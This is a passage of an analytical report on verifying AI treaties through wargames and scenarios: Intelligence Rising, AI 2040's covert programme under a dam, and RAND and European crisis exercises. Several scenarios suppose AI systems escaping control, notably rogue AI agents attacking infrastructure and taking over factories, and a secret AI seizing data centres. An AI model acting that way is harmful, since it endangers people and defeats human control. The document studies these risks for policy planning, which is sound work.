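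In this example the Chinese team also knows exactly what Alphabet did, because the facilitator has announced it. State A had only satellite images of a building with a lot of cooling. Intelligence Rising therefore covers the decision to cheat and the reaction to a known breach much better than it covers a dispute over ambiguous evidence.

### What the facilitators saw

Few of the games produced an agreement to slow the most advanced AI or develop it jointly. When facilitators ran the defection check after a treaty, at least one team with a lot of talent usually tried to cheat. Races often led to negotiations near the end of the game, but the two governments usually couldn't agree on terms under time pressure. When they did sign a hurried agreement, defections often followed, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting.

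Players rarely prioritized audits of AI companies, even though most games involved deception. For example, a company might sign a treaty promising to finish all the safety research before making its models more capable, then secretly break that promise. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. Theft was also extremely common, and teams that had played well could discover near the end that a rival had copied their AI.

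The facilitators noticed that military build-ups could be less destabilising than build-ups of cyber power. They suggest this may be because teams inevitably arm in public but can often develop cyber power in secret. This fits Coe and Vaynman's point that visible weapons, such as large warships, are easier to limit.

American elections, which the facilitator decides with dice every second turn, also threatened agreements. After a Republican president replaced a Democratic one, other teams could often no longer rely on American commitments. Gruetzemacher told Axios in March 2025 (*Seeing the future of AI*) that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Events since then have been more mixed, as a Republican president agreed to the AI incident channel with China in 2026.

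Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that the best outcomes require governments to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and eventually sign treaties with rigorous verification of states and companies. Even when a treaty held, the facilitator usually still rolled a die to decide whether the finished AI was safe.

### The Singapore Agreement

Gruetzemacher ran one online game, possibly among the 43, that shows in more detail how a treaty can collapse. Over six simulated years, the US team persuaded the others to accept the Singapore Agreement, named after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would stop Alphabet's research into new capabilities, China would do the same with Tencent, and all safety research would be public. The early agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. It also didn't cover companies that no player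 controlled.

China had been making secret moves since the first round, and it came close to winning through cyber power alone. The US team agreed to ignore Alphabet's development of cyber weapons, in breach of the agreement. Alphabet went further and researched human-level decision-making, a step towards artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost any task as well as a person). China attacked the company's headquarters, the United States responded with nuclear weapons, and China then took over the world.

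Alphabet had done its research openly, so an inspector would have had nothing to uncover. Its player would have preferred secrecy but hadn't understood how secret actions worked. The agreement had another gap because China's player, who had to amend the text quickly, accidentally left out a line committing China to a no-hacking agreement. The US team signed without noticing.

The US team's complicity may be the most realistic part. The agreement relied on each government to police its own company, and the American government stopped once it feared losing. An international inspectorate might have helped, at least if it had the right to enter Alphabet's data centres without American permission.

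### How far the rules encourage cheating

The Singapore Agreement restricted AI research but not the other ways to win. China could comply with the research limits and still win through cyber power, in which case a US team that complied would have lost. One US player said afterwards that the game needed a way for everyone to win together. If a treaty that lasted to the final round had counted as a shared victory, the same players might well have kept to it.

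Players also know roughly when the game will end. A team that cheats in the last round faces no later sanctions, and in the inspection game, only certain detection can deter cheating when the penalty is zero. One would therefore expect sensible players to defect at the last minute, whatever they think of AI treaties. A real government has no final round, but it might reason in much the same way if it believed that the first country to build superintelligence would be beyond punishment.

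The defection check probably also adds to the cheating, because the facilitator asks every party whether it wants to defect, which may lead some players to try it who would never have thought of it. The rule itself makes defection harder when the parties have worked on verification, so the games can't be used as evidence that verification works.

"Usually at least one" defection may also make cheating by individual teams sound more common than it is. If four teams each complied 84% of the time, independently of one another, about half of all treaties would still have at least one defector (1 − 0.84^4). At the same rate of cheating, so would 29% of treaties between two parties and 97% of treaties between 20. A treaty with many members would therefore need to survive some cheating.

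### Missing counts and Western players

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give no count of agreements or defections. After each game, facilitators could fill in a form recording the main events and how prominent themes such as agreements were. They did so for only 17 of the 43 games. They also wrote reports to clients for about a quarter of the games.

A fourth author, who had not run any games, prepared a summary of each facilitator's forms. The three facilitators separately listed their answers to three broad questions, then discussed and grouped them. This is more careful than simply asking for impressions. But the same three people also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions, shared lessons between games and co-wrote the paper, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

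Even with perfect records, there would be too few treaties to estimate the defection rate precisely. Suppose five games had produced a treaty and players had defected from four of those treaties. If the five were a random sample of possible games, the 95% confidence interval for the defection rate would run from about 28% to 99%.

The 43 games were not a random sample, since groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. AI companies arranged four games and insurance companies arranged two. Most of the rest were for universities, training courses, student groups and think tanks. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who had expert knowledge of AI or was training to work in the field. Of the 35 games with a recorded country, 21 were for groups in Britain and none was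 for a group in China.

Many players felt more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones, but it isn't clear that the more confident players were more accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. The players representing China and its technology company often spent most of their turns at the same table, though the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The finding that Chinese companies rarely deceive their government could therefore reflect Western players' beliefs about China rather than how Chinese companies would behave.

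In a compliance dispute, State A's main problem is working out what State B's refusals mean. A game in which Westerners play both sides can't help much with that.

### What survives

The neglect of audits is one of the stronger findings, because players who worry about AI risk would presumably be keener on audits than the average minister. They would presumably also be more willing to wait, but no team ever delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had built such a system, and this frequently led to better outcomes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution is perhaps less realistic.

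The limit of two actions explains part of the neglect, since an audit displaces something that seems more urgent. Real governments have more staff, but their leaders' attention is limited too. The students who negotiated over nuclear command systems argued at length about verification, but the US team knew from its instructions that Congress would expect this. If no one at home insists on verification, a delegation may well spend its time on other things.

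Well-resourced teams may also be the most likely to cheat. This is partly built into the dice rolls, but real AI development also favours those with the most researchers and computing power. An inspectorate with a small budget should probably concentrate on the largest developers, while keeping some capacity to look for hidden sites.

Different players also repeatedly had companies break treaties that their governments intended to keep. So if State B's government denies running a covert programme at the 150-megawatt site, it could be telling the truth as far as it knows. In that case, State A would do better to offer B help investigating the company than to threaten sanctions.

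The advice to build trust for years is harder to assess. Teams that do so and then pay for verification may be the least inclined to cheat, so their treaties might have lasted without any inspectors. Organisers could separate the two explanations by starting every game with the same signed treaty and varying only the strength of verification. This would also solve the problem that few games produce a treaty to study.

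### The version with a policy tree

In 2023, the designers added a policy tree based on research into how to govern the most advanced AI models. This could affect the findings about verification in particular, because if the tree includes audits or inspections, players no longer have to invent them and might choose them more often. Gruetzemacher and colleagues exclude games played with the tree from their analysis, and no one appears to have published results on agreements from those games. CSER says that organisers survey players before and after games and that publications will follow, but the surveys concern the effect on players more than what happens to treaties.

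TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025) describes a later game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The US team cut off all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan. No team reported an agreement. In the game's 2027, one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

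TIME notes that the rules assume powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Gruetzemacher, who moderated, wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now manages Intelligence Rising, also presented a simulation called Science 2030 at a June 2026 session with Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026) describes the simulation as a test of the next five years of AI for science.

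## A written test of cheating: the covert programme in AI 2040

In Intelligence Rising, a roll of the dice decides whether a secret AI project stays secret. The AI Futures Project instead tried to work out whether such a project would be discovered. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published on 9 July 2026, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. In one branch, China cheats by running a covert programme under a hydroelectric dam.

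### One group plays every side

AI 2040 is a written scenario, so it has no players. Six people wrote it and chose what China hid, where the Americans looked and what happened next. Brendan Halstead led the modelling of covert programmes, according to Timewell's (2026) guide to the scenario.

Scenario writers have more time than players, so they can calculate how long a hidden site would need, publish the result and correct it when a reader finds a mistake. AI Futures Project was still making corrections in late September. It calls its method "scenario scrutiny" and argues that most AI policy proposals look worse once someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which they succeed.

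But authors can't easily surprise themselves. Whoever decides where China hides its chips already knows how the Americans will search for them. A live State B team wouldn't know this, and might try something nobody on the American side had thought of.

The scenario also makes different assumptions about the two governments. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains that America makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave as they plausibly would, which includes cheating when they have a reason to. The branch about the dam therefore tests Chinese cheating against an unusually wise and attentive American government. A distracted one might take years longer to notice the same site.

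### The deal and the chips it misses

In the scenario, the two countries make their deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all to data centres that the other side can audit. After a pause, companies resume building more capable models in January 2030, under a ceiling that the governments raise together, and no one builds superintelligence until 2040.

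New chips are easier to track than existing ones, because only a few factories can make advanced chips and auditors can follow each shipment. To start a covert programme, China therefore has to divert existing chips before the two countries finish counting them.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. Astral Codex Ten puts the share of existing chips that the two countries could track down slightly lower, at 98.5%. Most chips are in buildings that are too large and use too much power to hide, and investigators would find many of the others through chip companies' sales records. The lower figure makes the hidden remainder 1.5% instead of 1%, or half as large again.

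The scenario gives the Chinese programme about 500,000 H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. If the 500,000 are the missing 1.5% of China's own stock, China would own about 33 million, or a sixth of the total. If the United States owned 120 million and hid the same share, it would be hiding 1.8 million. Hidden American chips might then be the larger danger, but this branch of the story doesn't test that possibility.

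Existing chip smuggling provides a rough check on the 500,000 figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power at the time. The scenario's figure looks modest by comparison, but a covert programme has to hide its chips for years from inspectors who are looking for them, whereas a smuggler only has to hide the sale because the buyer can run the chips in an ordinary data centre.

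### Under the dam

At 1.4 kilowatts each, 500,000 H100s would need 700 megawatts, almost five times as much as State B's suspicious site. Newer chips might need half that or less. Either way, the programme needs a large power supply that doesn't appear in grid records and a way to get rid of the heat.

A dam can provide both, because it generates electricity on the spot and the river carries the heat away. It also gives China an innocent explanation for guards, tunnels and heavy construction. Each of the 32 main turbines at the Three Gorges Dam, China's largest power station, produces about 700 megawatts. An American analyst who knew how much water went through the dam and how much electricity came out might notice that one turbine's share, about 3%, was missing, but a small error in measuring the water could account for that.

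The people and the chips may be harder to hide than the building. A site of this size needs engineers, who might reveal the work to their families or over the phone, and the chips' previous owners are supposed to know where they went. One commenter on the scenario put the chance that espionage would expose a covert programme at over 70%, though this was for a stricter agreement in which governments had already destroyed the world's advanced chip factories.

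The same commenter pointed out that AI chips mostly fail after about five years. If half of the programme's chips fail every five years, 250,000 would be left in 2034 and 125,000 in 2039. Replacing them would require new chips from factories full of auditors, which would give the Americans another chance to discover the programme.

Detection methods should also improve. AI Futures Project hopes in particular for two "AI Silver Bullet" technologies: audits that reveal what an AI system is doing without exposing its owner's secrets, and reliable lie detectors. It expects these to make both countries very confident by 2040 that no covert programme exists. With a working lie detector, State A could ask State B's officials whether they had an undeclared site. But State B could refuse to let them take the test, which would lead to another dispute about access.

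### How long the programme would need

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly build better successors. These systems still need chips to run experiments. The group's best guess is that an explosion would be six times slower with a tenth of the computing power for research, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times slower. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving today.

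A rough calculation shows what this means for the dam. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents are used for AI research. Suppose that without a deal, the leading company would have 20 million of these and would get through an intelligence explosion in a year. The hidden programme has 40 times less. If every tenfold reduction makes the explosion six times slower, a 40-fold reduction makes it slower by a factor of

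6^(log₁₀ 40) ≈ 6^1.6 ≈ 18.

The programme would therefore need about 18 years, or 7 to 28 across the interval. The 20 million chips and the one-year explosion are invented, but the result fits Astral Codex Ten's report that the hidden chips would take more than a decade to give China a decisive lead.

The table repeats the calculation for larger stocks of chips. The last column assumes, again for illustration, that the programme has a 10% chance of being exposed each year.

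| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed (80% interval) | Chance of staying hidden that long |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, the scenario's figure | 18 (7 to 28) | 15% |
| 1.6 million, the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling | 7 (4 to 10) | 48% |
| 3 million, or 1.5% of the world's chips | 4 (3 to 6) | 66% |

A small programme progresses slowly and has to stay hidden for longer. A larger one would be easier to find, which the constant 10% does not reflect. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 3 million H100s would use more than 4,000 megawatts.

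### Less than one chance in ten

To win, the covert programme has to stay hidden and progress fast enough. AI 2040 puts the chance of both at less than 10% and concludes that the strategy "would not be worth taking in the first place", in a passage that a reader quotes on the AI Futures Project blog.

The rough model gives a similar answer. China starts in 2029 and has to finish before the lawful companies reach superintelligence in 2040, so it has 11 years. Given the interval of 7 to 28 years, it has about a one in four chance of needing less than 11. A programme that fast would typically take about eight years, and its chance of staying hidden that long is 43%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about a 10% chance that China finishes in time without being detected.

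With 1.6 million hidden chips, the same method gives almost 50%. The claim that cheating would fail therefore depends heavily on the initial count of chips. Missing 1.5% of China's stock may be tolerable, but missing 5% probably isn't, and the governments would have to sign the deal before they knew how much the count had missed.

The count also relies on equipment and procedures that don't exist yet. Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take a year or two to prepare. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. (As the title suggests, his main objection is political.)

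### Free research for the cheat

The plan requires companies to publish all their AI research so that governments can see what is being developed and ban what looks dangerous. But the engineers under the dam can read it too. Each published improvement in algorithms lets them do more with the same chips, adding to whatever they discover themselves.

Suppose that published research doubles the efficiency of AI training every two years. After ten years, 500,000 chips, if none had failed, would do work that would have required 16 million in 2029. That is close to the 20 million the leading company had in the earlier calculation.

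The group's answer is to let lawful AI improve mainly through more chips rather than better algorithms, because extra chips in an audited data centre do not help a hidden programme. Publication helps a little, since a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals will get for free. But Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation. A critic in the AI Futures Project discussion of the scenario doubts that regulators could slow that progress by more than a factor of two. He imagines an American agency of 200 people trying to decide whether an Indian company has published enough detail about a new training method, while its staff also answer complaints about biased models and a data centre that harms fish.

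The critic would prefer to destroy the chip factories and much of the existing stock of chips, because physical objects are easier to police than ideas. One author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make covert programmes more dangerous. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which gives little advantage in a world full of advanced AI, could slowly put its owner in the lead if other AI development had stopped. The critic thinks it is at least as likely that covert programmes would be more dangerous under Plan A, because a secret AI could take over some of the huge data centres and robot factories that the plan allows. Without those, it would have to build its own in plain sight.

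### What America does about a suspicion

If the deal breaks down, the scenario relies on "mutually assured compute destruction". Algorism, a website that praises the plan but calls it incomplete, says each side's newest computers would be on territory the other side can reach. Rival powers would also install devices in each other's data centres to enforce pauses in training. A country that openly broke the agreement would lose the computers it needed to profit from the breach.

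This threat works better against an open breach than a hidden one. If the Americans destroyed China's declared data centres and China retaliated, the chips under the dam would survive and matter more. The missile strikes in "Optimal China" raised the same problem. To end the programme, the Americans would have to hit the dam. That could flood the towns downstream, so they would want to be very sure the chips were there.

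They probably wouldn't be sure. A typical compliance dispute would involve evidence like a missing 3% of a dam's output, an intercepted call about cooling pumps and a few thousand chips that a bankrupt company can't account for. The plan deliberately includes little formal process for settling such disputes. In reply to the critique *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, the group says it debated how much structure to impose and settled on public research and the threat of destruction, leaving governments to "muddle through" and handle everything else case by case. It would accept a better institution if someone designed one.

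For challenge inspections, the response is therefore the least developed part of the story. An exercise could begin where the calculation ends. Organisers could give the American team the three clues above and the Chinese team a dam, without telling the Americans whether anything was underneath it. The organisers could then see whether anyone proposed a step between a diplomatic complaint and an air strike.

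### Cheating without winning

The reader who quoted the 10% figure disagreed with the conclusion. He argued that slowing America could be a goal in itself, so China would gain by joining the deal and running a covert programme even if the programme never succeeded. The group doesn't appear to have replied.

The objection combines two decisions, whether China signs the deal and whether it then complies. America slows down because China signs, and it slows down just as much if China complies. To show that China should cheat, the reader would have to compare cheating with complying, rather than with having no deal.

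Suppose that China values an unrestricted race at 10 points, because it would probably lose, honest membership at 50 and secret victory at 100. If it cheats, it has a 10% chance of winning and a 60% chance of being caught, which restarts the race. In the remaining 30% of cases the programme stays hidden but is too slow to matter, so China gets the same 50 points as an honest member. Cheating is then worth

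0.1 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 31 points.

This is better than no deal, but well below the 50 points China would get by complying.

His objection becomes stronger as the years pass. The plan is for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders, so China would no longer expect to lose a race that restarted in 2036. If the value of a restarted race to China rose from 10 points to 45, above the break-even point of about 42, cheating would be worth 52, slightly more than compliance. The threat of destruction is supposed to prevent this by making a collapse damaging for everyone, but it works only if China believes that America would carry it out over a hidden site.

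America could also decide to overlook a small covert programme in order to save the deal. China would then lose almost nothing by being caught, and even a 10% chance of victory would make cheating attractive. As in the inspection game, deterring cheating requires a penalty as well as a low chance that the cheating succeeds.

Fear of AI may not be enough to replace that penalty. Another participant in the discussion argued that two frightened governments would agree on a lower ceiling, but each would still gain power by secretly going a little above it. This assumes that a slightly more capable AI would be an advantage to its owner. If it were mainly a danger, their situation would be closer to a stag hunt.

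### Doubts within the project

The day after publishing the scenario, the AI Futures Project listed the parts it would like other people to improve. Its team had different intuitions about covert programmes while writing and remains substantially uncertain. It thinks further work could improve the analysis a good deal and is considering cash prizes for useful research.

One of its questions is whether governments or companies could act now to make covert programmes much less viable later. A register of chip sales seems the obvious candidate, because so much depends on the first count. Another question is whether lawful companies could favour algorithms that work well only on very large numbers of chips, and so would be little use to a covert programme under a dam.

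A hidden programme might also avoid most of the work by stealing a finished model. In the scenario, the two countries quickly become confident that they can prevent this, so they allow development to resume in January 2030. The group says the date could slip without harming the plan, but the countries must eventually agree on whether theft is possible. Astral Codex Ten describes connections so slow that copying a model out of a data centre would take decades, and guards who search people for USB drives. These measures wouldn't stop a programme from questioning a lawful model and training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The group has proposed limits on what a cheat could gain this way and is asking for better ones.

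It also recommends a more careful study of how often comparable agreements have collapsed. The answer would affect the estimate for covert programmes, because a site that is ten years from success in 2029 may be only three years away if the deal fails in 2036, and China would no longer need to hide it after that.

The group hasn't decided whether the deal should ban weapons designed with advanced AI. A ban would give a covert programme something valuable to build well before it reached superintelligence, so the figure of less than 10% might be for the wrong kind of victory. Without a ban, both countries could openly race to develop such weapons.

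## Crisis exercises: how officials respond to ambiguous evidence

AI 2040 leaves governments to deal with a suspected covert programme case by case, and its account of how they would do so is imagined. RAND has run games in which real officials and analysts respond to an AI crisis with incomplete evidence. No country in these games has signed a treaty limiting its AI, so players can't accuse anyone of a violation or demand an inspection. The games provide evidence about how people react to uncertain information about a rival, which is only one part of a compliance dispute.

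### Two hours to advise the president

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" method. In this format, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee, the senior US officials who advise the president on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting.

An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss options their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn the crisis usually gets worse, and the players repeat these steps before reviewing their first decisions. The exercise takes two hours and requires no preparation.

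By October 2025, RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player-hours, according to RAND researcher Rich Girven. That works out at about 13 players per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds.

Much of the series has little to do with disputes between states. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven and colleagues, 2026) covers 26 games about lost jobs and economic disruption.

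The short format lets RAND repeat a scenario with different groups, so one eccentric player can't determine the overall result. But in a two-hour session, 13 people have only about nine minutes each, and briefings reduce that further. The organisers also write both turns in advance, so the players' first decision doesn't change the second turn. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' classification, this makes the sessions closer to decision games than to tabletop exercises.

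A bigger limitation for studying escalation is that nobody plays China. The players can recommend an ultimatum or a call to Beijing, but they never find out how Beijing would respond.

### Learning of a Chinese advance

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), RAND's first report in the series, covers six runs of the scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company says it has already crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

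Players had to judge whether either claim was technically credible, and they wanted the government to be able to check. But they looked for ways to keep up without waiting for proof. They often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

The players disagreed about what to do about China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Players who put more weight on safety were willing to sacrifice some of the American lead to reach an entente with China. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

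Better intelligence would have settled only part of this disagreement. Even if everyone had been certain that the Chinese programme was real, a player who feared Chinese dominance and a player who feared uncontrolled AI would still have had different reasons to act on it. They were in effect playing different games, one closer to a prisoner's dilemma and the other closer to a stag hunt. A government divided in this way could remain just as divided about how to respond even after a perfect inspection report.

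The money would at least be fairly easy to trace. If half of the $200 billion went on AI data centres, at $50,000 for each chip and its share of the building, China would have 2 million chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need 2,800 megawatts, almost as much as 19 sites like State B's. American satellites would be very unlikely to miss all of that construction, but the images wouldn't show whether AGI was 12 months or 12 years away.

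Girven lists credible technical verification among the needs that came up across the six runs. The players needed it even to assess the American company's claim to have built AGI, although the company was in their own country and they could visit it without anyone's permission. If American officials can't tell whether such a claim is true, foreign inspectors with managed access to a Chinese laboratory are unlikely to do better. This is a good reason for a treaty to limit computation, which inspectors have some hope of counting, rather than the abilities of the finished model.

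### An attack with no known culprit

Robot Insurgency was more useful for studying ambiguous evidence because the organisers withheld one important fact until halfway through. RAND ran it four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

The players first learn of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players receive confirmation that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own.

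| | Before players knew the culprit | After they learned it was AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| The situation | A deadly attack that could have come from China, terrorists or an AI | Uncontrolled agents spreading worldwide and taking over factories, with unknown motives |
| Role for China | Enemy or partner, depending on who was responsible | Partner in stopping the agents |
| Use of force | If China was responsible, an assertive response to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Attacks on the agents, from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons |
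| What players wanted to know | Who did it, and whether more attacks were coming | What the AI wanted, and how to communicate with it |

Players in all four runs argued during the first turn over who was responsible for the attack. They said an attack by China would be an act of war. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the two countries would have to cooperate quickly to lock down their networks. The players thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking for its help.

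They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. In a treaty dispute, State A could similarly tighten its own security or move satellites to watch State B's site before deciding whether B had broken the treaty.

The second turn changed the players' view of China a good deal. Players in every run said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and that a back channel set up in advance would help. But they also worried that China or another state would take advantage of the crisis, and they asked for ways to deter this. It would be hard to explain both aims to China over a line that the two governments had never used before.

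After players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack, they still did not know who had made the agents. They wanted to trace the agents' origin or owner and find out whether the attack was an accident. Responsibility and intent would also matter at the 150-megawatt site, where inspectors might find a forbidden training run without learning whether State B's government had ordered it, tolerated it or not known about it.

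Two features of the exercise complicate the comparison between turns. The crisis also became much worse in the second turn, so the scale of the danger, rather than the identity of the attacker, may explain some of the enthusiasm for cooperation. And the new information was certain, whereas a real investigation might only have raised the probability of a rogue AI from 40% to 60%, giving the president much less basis for deciding whether to call Beijing or prepare to fight it.

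Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. All 11 players in the last run had worked in government, while nine of the 12 in the run before it were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues combine the four runs and don't report what each group finally recommended, so readers can't tell whether the officials were more cautious than the analysts.

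### Why suspicion can't always wait

An invented example shows why the players cared so much about who was responsible. Suppose that only China or a rogue AI could have launched the attack, and that the United States would lose the following number of points for each response.

| Response | Loss if China did it | Loss if a rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 2 | 10 |
| Work with China | 10 | 2 |
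| Strengthen defences and keep investigating | 5 | 5 |

If p is the probability that China did it, confrontation has an expected loss of 10 − 8p and cooperation has an expected loss of 2 + 8p. The president's best choice is confrontation when p is above 62.5%, cooperation when p is below 37.5%, and waiting when p is in between. At 50%, finding out for certain would reduce the expected loss from 5 points to 2, so that information would be worth up to 3 points.

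In the earlier Bayesian example, after one alarm, B's friend saw a 32% chance that B was cheating, while State A saw a 79% chance. If both faced losses like these, the friend would offer to work with B just as A began to confront B, and each could defend its choice.

The range in which waiting makes sense depends on how dangerous it is to wait. If the United States expects further attacks, and the loss from waiting rises from 5 points to 7, waiting is never the best choice. The president then has to confront China if it is more likely than not to be guilty, and otherwise cooperate. The players similarly said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses and more preventive action.

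But the example doesn't explain why they leaned towards aggression rather than cooperation, because with these losses impatience also makes it sensible to cooperate at any probability below 50%. Perhaps a forceful response to 26 deaths is easier to defend than an offer of help to a possible attacker.

State A would feel less of this pressure over an undeclared data centre, because the site would cause no deaths while analysts studied it. The pressure would grow if A believed the site could produce a decisive advantage within weeks. A's patience could therefore depend as much on how fast it thought AI was advancing as on its evidence about the site.

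### When a problem becomes a crisis

The American players knew that they were in a crisis, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had more difficulty deciding whether they were in one. They took part in three exercises that RAND Europe ran with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, who played members of their country's cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

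Criminals in the scenario are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes it. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safety constraints, and anyone can download its weights. The government could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but that would give it no control over the new model.

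Officials in all three sessions discussed when a rising number of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine problem for cybersecurity agencies. Without clear triggers, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. One of their main recommendations was to set escalation thresholds in advance.

Gradual growth makes the decision harder. If attacks increase by 10% a week, no week looks much worse than the last, yet the number doubles in a little over seven weeks. A rule that ministers must meet once attacks have doubled would force the discussion in the eighth week, even if no one felt alarmed.

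An AI treaty would need a similar rule in addition to its compute threshold. A training run that exceeds 10^26 operations by 1% breaks the treaty but hardly justifies alerting the president, while ten runs just below the threshold, all at sites near a military base, might justify it even though they don't break the treaty. If the parties agreed beforehand on which anomalies called for a private question, a formal consultation or a meeting of ministers, State B could take a private question less personally. But it could also keep its activities just below each trigger, as it could with the automatic inspections that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose.

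The European exercises also put officials in a position closer to State B's than to State A's. To act against FlowGPT's developer, a national champion, they had to admit that their own policy had failed and accept political and economic damage. They could not evaluate the model independently, so they depended on the company's possibly biased account of its risks. State B's government might deny a breach for the same reasons, even if it had never wanted its company to cheat. Threatening State B with sanctions would then give its government more reason to deny the breach.

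Officials also disagreed over whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with close allies or more widely, including with potential adversaries. State A would face the same choice about its satellite images if it wanted other governments to support an inspection.

### Minutes to judge intent

The officials in these exercises had at least the length of a meeting to think. In September 2026, about two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains proposals for incidents in which leaders might have only minutes. It presents American and Chinese perspectives from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who had both taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks.

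The dangerous case is an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network or starts a military cyber operation. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports Sisson's argument that only humans should have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the operation.

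Jiang proposes that AI should never decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments can't use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. The agreement on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described in November covers some of these proposals. None of these promises would be easy to verify, because most of the evidence is in secret software, as it was in the students' treaty on nuclear command systems.

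Jiang also proposes a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. He worries that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Over the hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

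Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that Chinese officials would answer in time. They refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon flew over the United States. Freeman argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to speak to Washington until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which may take days.

Her objection also affects how State A should interpret silence. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that State B ordered an attack. Suppose also that B would answer the hotline within half an hour 20% of the time if it were innocent and 10% of the time if it were guilty. If nobody answers in that time, A's estimate should rise only to 53%, because an innocent B would probably be silent too.

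Now suppose the two governments have practised using the hotline, so that an innocent B answers 90% of the time and a guilty one 60%. Silence then raises A's estimate of B's guilt to 80%, while an answer lowers it to 40%. A reliable hotline makes an unanswered call look much worse for B, which is a problem if the line has failed. An answer reassures A less than silence alarms it, because a guilty government would also gladly call its attack an accident.

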